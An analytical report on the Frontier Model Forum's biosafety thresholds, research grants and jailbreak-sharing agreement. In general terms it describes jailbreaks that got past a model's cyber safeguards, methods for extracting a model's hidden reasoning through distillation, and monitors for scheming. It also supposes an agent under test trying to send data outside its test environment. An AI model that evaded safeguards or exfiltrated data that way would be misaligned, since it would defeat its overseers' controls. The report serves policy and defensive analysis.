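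*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in May 2025, focuses on whether a model can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The FMF advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence, because a single test, such as a set of 200 questions, is unlikely to give a clear answer.

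So the company runs a controlled study in which 60 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Twelve of the 30 who use the model succeed (40%), compared with six of the 30 who use only online resources from 2023 (20%). With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points worse with the model to 43 points better. The company could recruit more people to narrow that range, but it would still have to decide for itself whether 20 points is "significant", because the FMF gives no figure.

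The choice of baseline could also change the answer. Suppose a third group of 30 people uses the free AI models available today, and ten people succeed. Compared with that group, the new model adds only about 7 percentage points.

The Frontier Model Forum says companies should use the threshold mainly to decide on further risk assessment or safeguards, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. If the company decides that its model has crossed the threshold, this advice does not require it to cancel the release. It might add a filter for biological questions and ask experts to attack it. The experts might then find a wording that gets past the filter.

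The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers then suggest who should learn what:

- **The public** can see the research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, the headline results with the human scores for comparison, and the study's limitations. The company should also publish one sample question, with dangerous details such as the name of a virus removed.
- **Trusted networks** can see the full threat model, the detailed interpretation of the results and an outline of how the company enhanced the model for the test. These networks can include government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. The detailed design of the novice study should go no further than this, and the company may keep it private.
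- **Those responsible for safeguarding against the risk**, such as the company and sometimes a government agency, can see the words that defeat the filter, the training data and the private questions. The company may tell more people about the weakness once it has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

Some of these assignments depend on the result. If a model crosses a threshold, its developer may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. Some experts want more disclosure when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can check the claim. The public may therefore learn least about the most dangerous models. There is a good reason for this, but it makes the trusted networks important. The FMF says who might belong to them, but not who must receive the information or who would check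 that the company had sent it.

FMF members still had no common way to report results soon after the tiers came out in March 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared that spring's reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against STREAM, a separate standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report included some useful details that the others left out. A few weeks is too short to judge whether the FMF's brief had any effect.

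### Where the members' thresholds differ

In a May 2025 comparison, the Frontier Model Forum found that its six members used slight variations on the same biosafety threshold. Companies revise their frameworks, so current versions may differ. The table shows the level in each framework closest to the core threshold. Microsoft's baseline comes from the June 2025 report on risk taxonomy.

| Company | Whom the model helps | Compared with | What they could then do |
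|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Other public research or tools | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
| Anthropic (CBRN-3) | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources of 2023 | Obtain, produce or deploy a CBRN weapon |
| Google DeepMind | An attacker with few resources | Not stated in the threshold | Become substantially more able to cause mass casualties |
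| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Other public research or tools | Succeed at complex chemical and biological work |
| Microsoft (High) | Someone with, for example, a science or engineering education | Currently available tools | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI (High) | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Create a known biological or chemical threat |

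All six companies worry about people who could not make such a weapon without help, but none gives a numerical threshold for how much help is too much.

The differences could still change a decision. Anthropic's threshold covers obtaining, producing *or* deploying a weapon, while Amazon's covers reliably producing *and* deploying one. A model that helped with production alone could cross Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's. The model in the example added 20 points compared with the resources of 2023, but only 7 compared with current AI models. From the same measurements, it would therefore look more dangerous under Anthropic's baseline than under Amazon's.

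The members also differ in how they treat skilled attackers. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had further thresholds for models that help experts or state programmes develop novel weapons. The FMF mentions these but leaves them out of the core threshold, because its members fully agree only on the importance of low-skilled attackers. A company that adopted only the core threshold would have a narrower framework than those three had.

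### Who influenced whom

Frontier AI frameworks first appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published an introduction to the idea. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published its first brief on the components of frameworks about a year later. In the FMF's annual report, its executive director claims "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks", but these dates support a more modest claim.

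The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, probably did more to spread safety frameworks than the briefs from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a framework, and 12 major developers had done so by April, according to the FMF. Bengio and colleagues also counted at least 12 in November, more than double the number a year earlier. A public promise with a deadline explains that increase better than optional briefs do. The FMF's components brief came out three months before the deadline, early enough to help companies that were still writing their frameworks. Its thresholds brief came out on 7 February 2025, days before the summit, probably too late to shape those first versions.

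The Seoul commitments also influenced the FMF, whose cyber report presents the core components of a framework as "in line with" them.

The FMF derived its core thresholds from the members' frameworks, so the similarity between the two is not evidence that the FMF influenced its members. Better evidence would be a company changing its framework after a brief came out and giving the brief as a reason. Outside researchers have cited the biology briefs in work on benchmarks and reporting standards, which shows that the briefs are useful for reference but doesn't show that any developer changed a test because of them.

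Like the FMF's technical reports, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies for a written safety framework with risk levels set in advance. But its drafters could have taken that structure from the Seoul commitments or the companies' own frameworks, which both predate the FMF's reports. The FMF's publications list includes no comment on the code, and its five public comments all went to the US government.

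The American record is better. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) commented on a draft guide to misuse risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in September 2024, and on NIST's outline for a standard on testing and evaluation a year later. In December 2024 it answered questions about chemical and biological models from the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST. *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) says that these answers drew on "the early efforts" of the AI-Bio workstream, so the workstream's ideas reached the officials responsible for the subject. Showing that NIST used them would require finding advice in a final NIST document that was in the FMF's comments but not in the draft. The FMF has not listed any publication that makes this comparison.

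### Whether describing practice freezes it

An objection to this method is that if the FMF describes what its members do and calls it best practice, the members already meet the standard when it comes out. Seeking consensus makes this worse because it tends to remove whatever only some members do, as happened with the thresholds for skilled attackers.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could settle the question of baselines by committing to safety standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and sharing information about their safeguards. This suggestion has the same weakness, since it would stop a company from falling behind the others but would not stop all of them from being too lax.

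The reply is that a young field has to agree on its terms before it can agree on standards. In 2025, Google called its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", Amazon called them "Critical Capability Thresholds", and Meta wrote about outcomes. Without shared terms, two companies could both report that a model had passed its biological safety tests, even if one had used a multiple-choice quiz and the other a laboratory study with novices. A standard set too early could also require the wrong test. A benchmark can stop distinguishing between models once their scores are high enough, and some models' training data includes the answers.

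Describing what companies do can also expose gaps. The FMF printed the thresholds side by side, which makes it easy to see that they use different baselines. It also points out in its cyber report that frameworks generally neglect highly skilled attackers, who may be able to do the most harm, and that there is little agreement on what "best practice" in security means.

The reply works well for the briefs of 2024 and early 2025, but it gets weaker the longer the same questions stay open. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) wrote that "it may be useful to establish consensus on what constitutes 'significant' uplift". It used the same words in its cyber report nine months later. Cyber risk may need a different answer, but the FMF's list shows no later brief that answers the question for biology either. The members have agreed on the word "significant" and should next agree on a number,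 or at least on a way to calculate one.

### How fast the briefs follow events

Two briefs from 2026 give some idea of how fast the programme works. The FMF published one, on chain-of-thought monitorability, on 27 January. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or cause harm. Monitorability is how much this reasoning reveals about what the model is really doing. OpenAI released o1, an early and prominent model of this kind, in 2024. The FMF listed safety tests of o1 that December, more than a year before it published the brief.

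On 3 June, the FMF published its brief on security practices for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as running code with little supervision. It had answered a US government request for information on the same subject on 9 March, so turning its position into a brief took about 12 weeks. This is quick for a document that several competing companies have to accept, but agents were not a new subject, and the FMF's taxonomy had already mentioned tests of them in December 2024.

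Biology was the slowest case. In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) was commenting on how general-purpose AI might interact with specialised biological models. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) followed almost 20 months later, on 31 July 2026. It warns that agents and biological tools may together have capabilities that do not show up when developers test them separately. A company that tests only its own model could therefore miss these capabilities, though the FMF still describes its findings as preliminary.

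Some delay is unavoidable, because experts have to meet, agree and remove dangerous details. Members can also warn each other privately under their information-sharing agreement long before a brief appears. Updating old documents should be easier, since member companies could send in their new wording. But the FMF's comparison of biology thresholds describes them as of May 2025, and its publications list showed no newer version by September 2026.

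## Paying for independent safety research

Companies build many of the tests that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) describes in its briefs, but they have an obvious reason to make their own tests easy. As part of its mandate to advance the science, the FMF therefore also pays outside researchers, mainly through the AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies and several philanthropic donors set up in October 2023.

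### Who decides what in a joint fund

Someone has to choose the research questions, because a call for proposals on laboratory biology won't attract a study of how companies decide to release their models. The funders can then pick the grantees themselves or appoint a panel or an outside manager to do it. The researchers also need models to study. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but only its developer can let researchers test it before release or with its safeguards switched off. Someone may also have the right to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks gives a company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but an open-ended right to delay would let the company suppress an embarrassing result.

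Funders who give up one of these powers can get much the same influence from another. If an independent panel picks every grantee but the companies write the list of topics, the panel can choose only among proposals on subjects the companies want studied.

The AI Safety Fund's founders decided that it would focus primarily on new evaluations and red-teaming techniques, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy, would run the fund with help from an advisory committee of independent experts, experienced grantmakers and experts from AI companies.

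Later calls for proposals were more specific. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity listed six topics, including how to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and how to stop people stripping safeguards from models with published weights. Applicants could also suggest other topics in the same field.

The fund was stricter about which models researchers could study. It would support only research on deployed versions of frontier models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents repeated this condition, which excluded models that developers were still training or using only internally.

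Applicants had to plan to publish openly and justify any limits, for example by explaining that a finding might help an attacker. The calls gave the companies no veto over publication. If they had one, it would more likely be in the agreement each grantee had to sign.

### Two rounds of grants

The fund's $12 million came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report doesn't break the total down by donor, so the companies' share is unclear.

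| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Date of awards | April 2024 | November 2025 |
| Recipients | 12 | 11 |
| Total | $4 million | More than $5.2 million |
| Average grant | About $333,000 | About $473,000 |
| Selection | By invitation | From over 100 proposals |

The first round paid for biosafety evaluations, ways to address dangerous capabilities, and methods for detecting deceptive behaviour by AI models. The second round came 19 months later. Its last application deadline was 31 January 2025, so applicants waited about nine months or more for a decision, while developers kept releasing new models.

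The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named the 11 second-round recipients in December 2025. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect "scheming", in which an AI agent secretly pursues aims its users did not give it. Another, Morgan State University, is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Synthetic content was one of the round's subjects, but no project title mentions it. The calls limited projects to a year, so most results should appear around the end of 2026 or later.

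The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, which leaves $2.8 million of the $12 million before management costs. But the FMF's executive director wrote in the annual report that the FMF had allocated "more than $10m" through the fund, which would leave less than $2 million. The report does not explain the difference of at least $800,000, which could be management costs or research outside the two rounds. At the second round's average grant size, the remaining money would pay for four to six more grants.

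The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have made any AI Safety Fund grants beyond the first two rounds. In late August 2026, its *AI Safety Fund* page still listed only those two, with the remaining money reserved for "narrowly-scoped research projects". Unless donors add more, the fund is fairly close to its end.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In his annual report letter, the executive director named only one funded project, the Virology Capabilities Test, which is SecureBio's set of questions on laboratory work with viruses. Dozens of expert virologists supplied the questions, according to xAI's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

 

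Virologists also reviewed the questions, many of which include original micrographs and photographs. A model has to work out what went wrong from a picture it probably did not see in training. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives an average expert accuracy of 22% on a test built from images of laboratory work, which is probably this one. The low score may mean that each question needs knowledge only a few specialists have. A model that scored 40% would easily beat the average expert and still get most of the questions wrong.

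Developers were still using the test in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places a model called Beam among the highest performers on the 107 questions that need no images, on which experts scored 21.1%. It lists 279 questions in the full test, down from the original 322, so scores on the two versions may not be comparable. The report also cautions that the test measures practical knowledge of virology "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

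xAI also lists the test in its safety policy, although it does not belong to the FMF. This is good evidence that a jointly funded test can be useful beyond the companies that paid for it.

### The bacterial biothreat benchmark

Nemesys Insights, a research company, organised its benchmark around the tasks an attacker would have to complete. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single total score can mislead, because a model might fail three-quarters of the questions but answer the rest well, and those might cover almost all of one task. The team drew up an outline of nine categories, 117 tasks and 1,361 queries so that evaluators can see where a model helps most.

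*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team turned this outline into prompts. They collected over 7,000 candidates by having people write prompts online, running red-team exercises and searching existing benchmarks. They then removed duplicates, checked quality and assessed whether each prompt could reveal uplift over ordinary search tools, which left 1,010 prompts.

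*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which the team ran the prompts through one frontier model and had people evaluate its answers. The paper concludes that the benchmark offers a viable way to assess biological risk quickly. A pilot on one model can show that the procedure works, but not that the benchmark separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. The team also recommends combining benchmarks with red teaming, partly because none of its experts has planned a biological attack and real attackers might think of attacks the experts haven't considered.

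The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* described the benchmark as complete in June 2025. The team published its papers that December, after the safety review. It withheld the details of four of the nine categories and offered the full outline on request to people with an established record in AI safety. In June 2026, the FMF's news list had no announcement that the prompts themselves were available. This caution is reasonable, but it means most outside researchers cannot check the prompts.

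### From an outside manager to the FMF

In its closure notice of 12 May, the Meridian Institute (2025) blamed a decline in upcoming projects and the funding environment for American non-profits, so the companies do not seem to have forced it to leave.

Meridian had never been fully separate from the companies. *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* describes the FMF as the Meridian Institute's partner, and Meridian planned to draw on the member companies' expertise. But its staff answered to Meridian's own board, whereas the FMF staff who took over answer to employees of the companies that build the models under study. The philanthropic donors have no seats on the FMF's board.

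According to an unverified copy of the AI Safety Fund's old home page, one reason for the transfer was the FMF's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers". That connection may well help the FMF choose useful projects, but it also creates the conflict of interest.

The manager changed during the second round. Meridian issued the calls and set the deadlines, and the FMF announced the winners. The FMF described "a rigorous review process" but did not name the reviewers or say whether company employees had a vote. Meridian may have done much of the selection before it closed.

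The fund also publishes fewer of its rules than it used to. In its 2024 calls, it required applicants to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy, declared itself "independent of its funders" and promised that critical views of them would not rule out a proposal. The FMF's announcement of the second-round winners and its August 2026 page on the fund contain neither the promise nor a conflict-of-interest policy. The old rules may still apply, but they matter more now than they did under Meridian, so the FMF should publish them along with the names of the reviewers.

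Grantees can also have conflicts of interest. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, which had both worked for the fund before, won second-round grants, and both also work with developers. SecureBio helped xAI build an internal test. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes how Nemesys tested a model for Amazon, an FMF member. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few groups have this expertise, but a group that depends on developers for contracts has a reason not to upset them.

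In Amazon's case, Nemesys still reported an unflattering result. It gave the model 120 prompts, and the model answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely refuse. Amazon published these figures. That counts in favour of both Nemesys and Amazon, though outsiders cannot know about results that companies have kept private.

### Whether company money buys access and speed

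One argument for industry funding is that researchers who refuse company grants may find nobody else to pay for their work. Meridian's closure shows how quickly a non-profit can run out of money. Companies also know which tests their safety teams need, and can start using a good one as soon as it is ready.

The fund's record supports part of this case. It made its first grants in April 2024, and both benchmarks were complete by June 2025, which is fast for tests that needed so many experts. The second-round awards, however, took a long time. The case for access is weaker still, because the fund paid only for research on deployed models. Companies could offer grantees earlier access, which would help some researchers more than a larger grant.

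The FMF has a better arrangement for publishing the results of a separate laboratory study, which it is funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The study compares novices who have an AI model with novices who have only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the results first, and its review determines whether and when they are published. Other funds could copy this for sensitive work, because it keeps dangerous details secret without letting the companies decide what the public learns.

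### Whether it steers research away from the funders

Even with the promise to tolerate critical views, a fund can avoid awkward research by requesting work on other subjects, without rejecting any critical applicants. All 11 second-round titles concern AI systems, the threats they might create or the people who use them. None is about whether companies follow their own safety frameworks or whether commercial pressure shortens their tests.

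One innocent explanation is that the fund supports technical research, so a study of corporate decisions would not fit. Technical work can also embarrass a funder, for example by showing that its safeguards fail. But someone else then has to pay for research on the companies' conduct. The FMF could provide better evidence on steering by publishing the subjects of the 90 or more unsuccessful proposals. If many were about the companies themselves, the concern would be much more serious.

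Companies can also give money to a fund that someone else controls. Granted AI, a website about grants, describes a £27 million British programme for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The government coordinates it, companies help fund it, and independent researchers do the work. According to the site, OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, which is more than half the size of the entire AI Safety Fund but only about a fifth of the British programme. The British government has its own reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies, including the investment they bring, but its officials do not report to a board of those companies' employees.

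## Sharing threats and weaknesses between competitors

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) shares warnings about new jailbreaks through a private channel that its members set up in March 2025. This is part of its third mandate, information sharing. Funded research can take a year or more to reach the companies' safety teams, but these warnings have to arrive much faster because the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models and attackers may also find it.

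### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief of May 2026, separates them:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, often before anything goes wrong | After a defined event, within a set time | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
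| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Companies, regulators and other oversight bodies | The company's own teams and those affected |

Suppose intruders steal an engineer's password and start copying a model's weights. The company's security team locks the account and works out what the intruders took (incident response). If a law covers such thefts, the company must also notify a government agency (incident reporting). It can also tell other developers how the intruders got in, so that they can check their own systems (information sharing).

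The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) runs only a channel for sharing information. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, the FMF said it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

The FMF also wants governments to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It argues that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties. This is probably true, but the separation also suits the FMF's members, because regulators never see warnings that stay in a private channel. A law can largely avoid the problem by requiring companies to report the event itself. A company whose weights had been stolen would have to report the theft whether or not it had told its competitors, so telling them would create no extra duty.

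### What the six companies agreed to

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* after about a year of work by its members' experts and lawyers. During that year, it also tried simpler briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the FMF helped them notify researchers at the other companies.

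The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about who might be attacking and how, along with technical signs of an attack.
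- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with CBRN weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

A company that receives information may use it for nine purposes, which overlap a good deal:

| Permitted use | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build profiles of attackers and detect them sooner |
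| Safe development of models | Create training examples that close a known safety gap |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures for a specific threat |
| Model evaluations | Design benchmarks and red-team exercises |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Study safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
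| Monitoring and detection | Spot abnormal behaviour, intrusions or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

Sharing is voluntary, and the FMF has not mentioned any penalty for a company that reads its competitors' warnings but never sends its own.

Little is known about how the sharing works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that the Forum's legal and technical infrastructure keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but has not explained who inside each company can read shared information, whether a sender can restrict it to some members, or what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

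### Why the agreement limits both scope and use

The limits on scope are meant to keep the channel useful. The FMF wants to connect the teams that build defences against particular dangers, and those teams would soon stop reading if most messages were irrelevant to their work. Meserole, the FMF's director, likewise asked Congress to value the usefulness of shared information over its quantity.

The limits on how recipients may use a report protect the sender. A good jailbreak report reveals what a company's filters look for and what they miss. Without limits, a competitor could quote the report to customers as proof that the sender's model is unsafe, or use it to work out how the sender built its product. Companies would then send vague reports or none.

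These limits are hard to enforce, however. An engineer who learns that a competitor's unreleased model is unusually good at finding software flaws can't forget it when her own company discusses its next launch. The best protection is probably to let only a few safety and security staff read the most sensitive items, but the FMF has not said whether its members do this.

### Three findings and what a member could do with them

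Suppose one member's red team discovers a style of conversation that gets its model to answer 30 of 40 test questions about dangerous chemistry that it normally refuses.

This is a jailbreak, so it fits the first category. It also concerns chemical weapons, one of the risks the FMF created the agreement to manage. If the jailbreak only made the model write rude poems, it might technically count as a flaw, but the other members would have little reason to want to know about it.

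The company then has to decide what to send and when. A useful warning would explain the technique in enough detail for others to reproduce it and include the success rate, the model versions affected and any fix that worked. It could leave out the model's dangerous answers, which the recipients don't need in order to test their own models. The company may want to fix its own model before sending the warning, but its competitors stay exposed in the meantime.

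The recipients can try the technique on their own models, train a filter to catch it and search their records for users who have already tried it. They may not use the information to improve their models in ways unrelated to safety or to win over the sender's customers. None of the nine uses explicitly covers passing it to a government, and the FMF has not said whether a recipient may do this if the sender agrees.

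The agreement itself does not require the company to tell a government. A weakness found in a company's own tests is usually not an "incident" as the FMF defines it, though some laws require incident reports and use different definitions. If someone had already used the jailbreak to cause serious harm, the company might well have to report it. A company may also have made its own promise, as Anthropic did in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) when it pledged to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks.

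Suppose an AI agent under test tries to send data outside its test environment, and a network filter stops it. This near miss probably counts as a capability of concern, because the model acted without human direction. The FMF thinks voluntary channels generally suit such cases better than formal reports. A useful message would describe the task, what the agent tried and which control stopped it, so that the other members could check whether their own test environments have that control. If the agent had reached someone else's system, as agents under test did in several cases in 2026, that system's owner, who is probably not an FMF member, would need to know first.

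Commercially sensitive results are harder to share. Suppose an unreleased model completes 17 of 20 simulated cyberattacks, while the company's current model completes nine. The result is in scope, but competitors would learn from the full report that a much stronger product is coming. The company could instead warn them that models may soon be able to carry out a particular kind of attack and share the test that revealed this, without the score, the training method or the launch date. Competitors could then test their own models for the ability and prepare safeguards, but they are not allowed to use the information to time their own launches. Because sharing is voluntary, companies probably withhold this kind of finding most often.

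### When Amazon found a flaw in Anthropic's model

A case in June 2026 tested how two members handle a weakness that one finds in the other's model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Amazon's researchers soon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite those safeguards and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one.

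*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, which he did that day. The next day, the US government banned Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the following day.

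The finding may not have justified the government's response. Anthropic reported that eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it was not alone in playing down the danger. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, called the response "way out of line" with the report's contents. Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities.

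It is unclear whether Amazon used the FMF channel or contacted Anthropic directly. The choice may have made no difference, because the published limits apply to what recipients do with information, and Amazon had found the flaw itself. The agreement gives a company some control over the secrets it shares, but probably not over what a competitor learns by testing its product.

The case could still discourage sharing. A month earlier, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had warned that information sharing quickly loses value if participants fear regulatory penalties, and companies have now seen a competitor's finding lead to a shutdown within days. But the sequence began with a conversation between Amazon and the government, and staying silent in the FMF channel does not protect a company from such conversations.

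One practical problem was that the companies and the government had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and the FMF later published its own draft, which is very similar. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the FMF's version. It scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures:

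- how much it adds to what attackers can already do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little skill and effort it takes to use;
- how easy it is to find.

The first measure matters most. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero, because older models could do the same work. Officials might have disputed the score, but they and Anthropic would at least have been arguing about the same question. The other members could also use the score to judge how quickly they need to act on a warning.

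The scale compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so it can hide a gradual rise in danger. A jailbreak rated serious in 2026 could score zero in 2028 because other models have caught up, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. The FMF advises against relying on the draft while it is open for comment.

### What the members have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had "successfully shared" information in the covered categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which either a legitimate scientist or an attacker might write. This is useful because a filter that blocks all such prompts would also block legitimate research.

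The Frontier Model Forum hoped to say more about these resources later in the year. As of 10 September, its list of briefs and reports included no title on dual-use prompts, though it may have shared the resources with members privately.

The FMF said in February that the shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to improve safety and security. In the May brief, it made the slightly stronger claim that the information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no example of an improvement either time.

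Several basic facts are missing from both accounts:

- how many items the members have shared, and in which categories;
- how many members have sent anything;
- how long a warning takes to reach the others after its discovery;
- how many items led a recipient to change a model or a safeguard.

The channel could therefore be anything from a daily exchange between security teams to a handful of documents a year. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) urge the companies to use it heavily and publish how much they use it. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the jailbreaks, but not a yearly total of items shared. A target for that total would be a mistake, since members could meet it by sending trivial items.

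### Adversarial distillation

The most widely reported use of the channel concerns adversarial distillation, a way of copying another company's model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers routinely do this with their own models to produce smaller versions that cost less to run. Distillation is adversarial when a developer does it on a large scale with another company's model, against that company's terms of service.

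The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief of February 2026, describes how the copying works. The copier sends carefully chosen prompts to the teacher, often through covert or indirect access, saves the answers and trains its student on them. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable, since it shows how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Developers usually hide the full reasoning, so copiers try to get at it in other ways:

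- They ask the model to set out its reasoning while it solves difficult problems.
- They give it a draft chain of reasoning and ask it to criticise and improve it.
- They ask it to mark another model's answers and explain the marks.

In a more elaborate method, the copier trains a third model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, then trains the student until the third model can no longer do so.

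A student revising for an exam might make any of the requests in the list, so a single request doesn't prove copying. Developers have to look for patterns across many requests, and sharing could help them find these. Someone who divides the copying among three companies' models looks less suspicious to each company. If one company recognises the pattern and describes it to the others, they can search for it in their own records.

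Google and OpenAI had both raised the problem publicly on 12 February 2026, Google in a threat report and OpenAI in a letter to a congressional committee. Anthropic published its own report on 23 February, the same day as the FMF's brief. Anthropic and OpenAI both identified the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a copier, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

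On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to detect attempts to copy their models. Two days later, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described this as a plan the companies had announced. But the *FMF Information Sharing* page, which collects the forum's statements on the subject, has no entry for April. The think tank was probably summarising press reports, so the evidence that sharing had begun comes from Bloomberg's sources.

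#### Whether this is about safety

Meserole argued to Congress that distillation is a safety risk because it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, so foreign rivals could use it to improve their own AI and then attack American targets. If the copier releases the student model openly, criminals can also use it without safeguards. The FMF's brief gives the example of coding, where a student model can learn to write and run code from its teacher model but learn little or nothing about when to refuse.

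The commercial case is at least as strong, because a competitor can obtain some of a model's abilities for much less than the company spent developing it. The think tank's brief treats the problem as industrial espionage, and Bloomberg describes Chinese competitors trying "to gain an edge in the global AI race".

The FMF's definition of authorised distillation also depends more on ownership than on danger. Distillation is authorised if it happens inside one company or if an open-source licence permits it. But a student model can lose its teacher's safeguards just as easily when the distillation is authorised, and an unauthorised student might be harmless, for example a mathematics tutor. The brief has no measurements of how much safety behaviour a student loses, which would help to show how large the safety problem is.

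Companies have both safety and commercial reasons to share warnings about distillation, and which matters more depends on what the copier takes. The safety case is strong if someone is extracting a model's hacking skills, but harder to separate from protecting a product if they are copying its general reasoning. Distillation also fits the agreement somewhat awkwardly, because the "threats" category covers unauthorised access, while a copier may be a paying customer who breaks the terms of service. Meserole told Congress that clearer legal guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable".

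Companies may share information about distillation more effectively because they have a commercial motive, since they all lose if someone succeeds in copying a model this way. A company that warns competitors about a jailbreak gives them most of the benefit and suffers some of the embarrassment itself. Distillation is therefore a poor guide to how well the channel works for other dangers.

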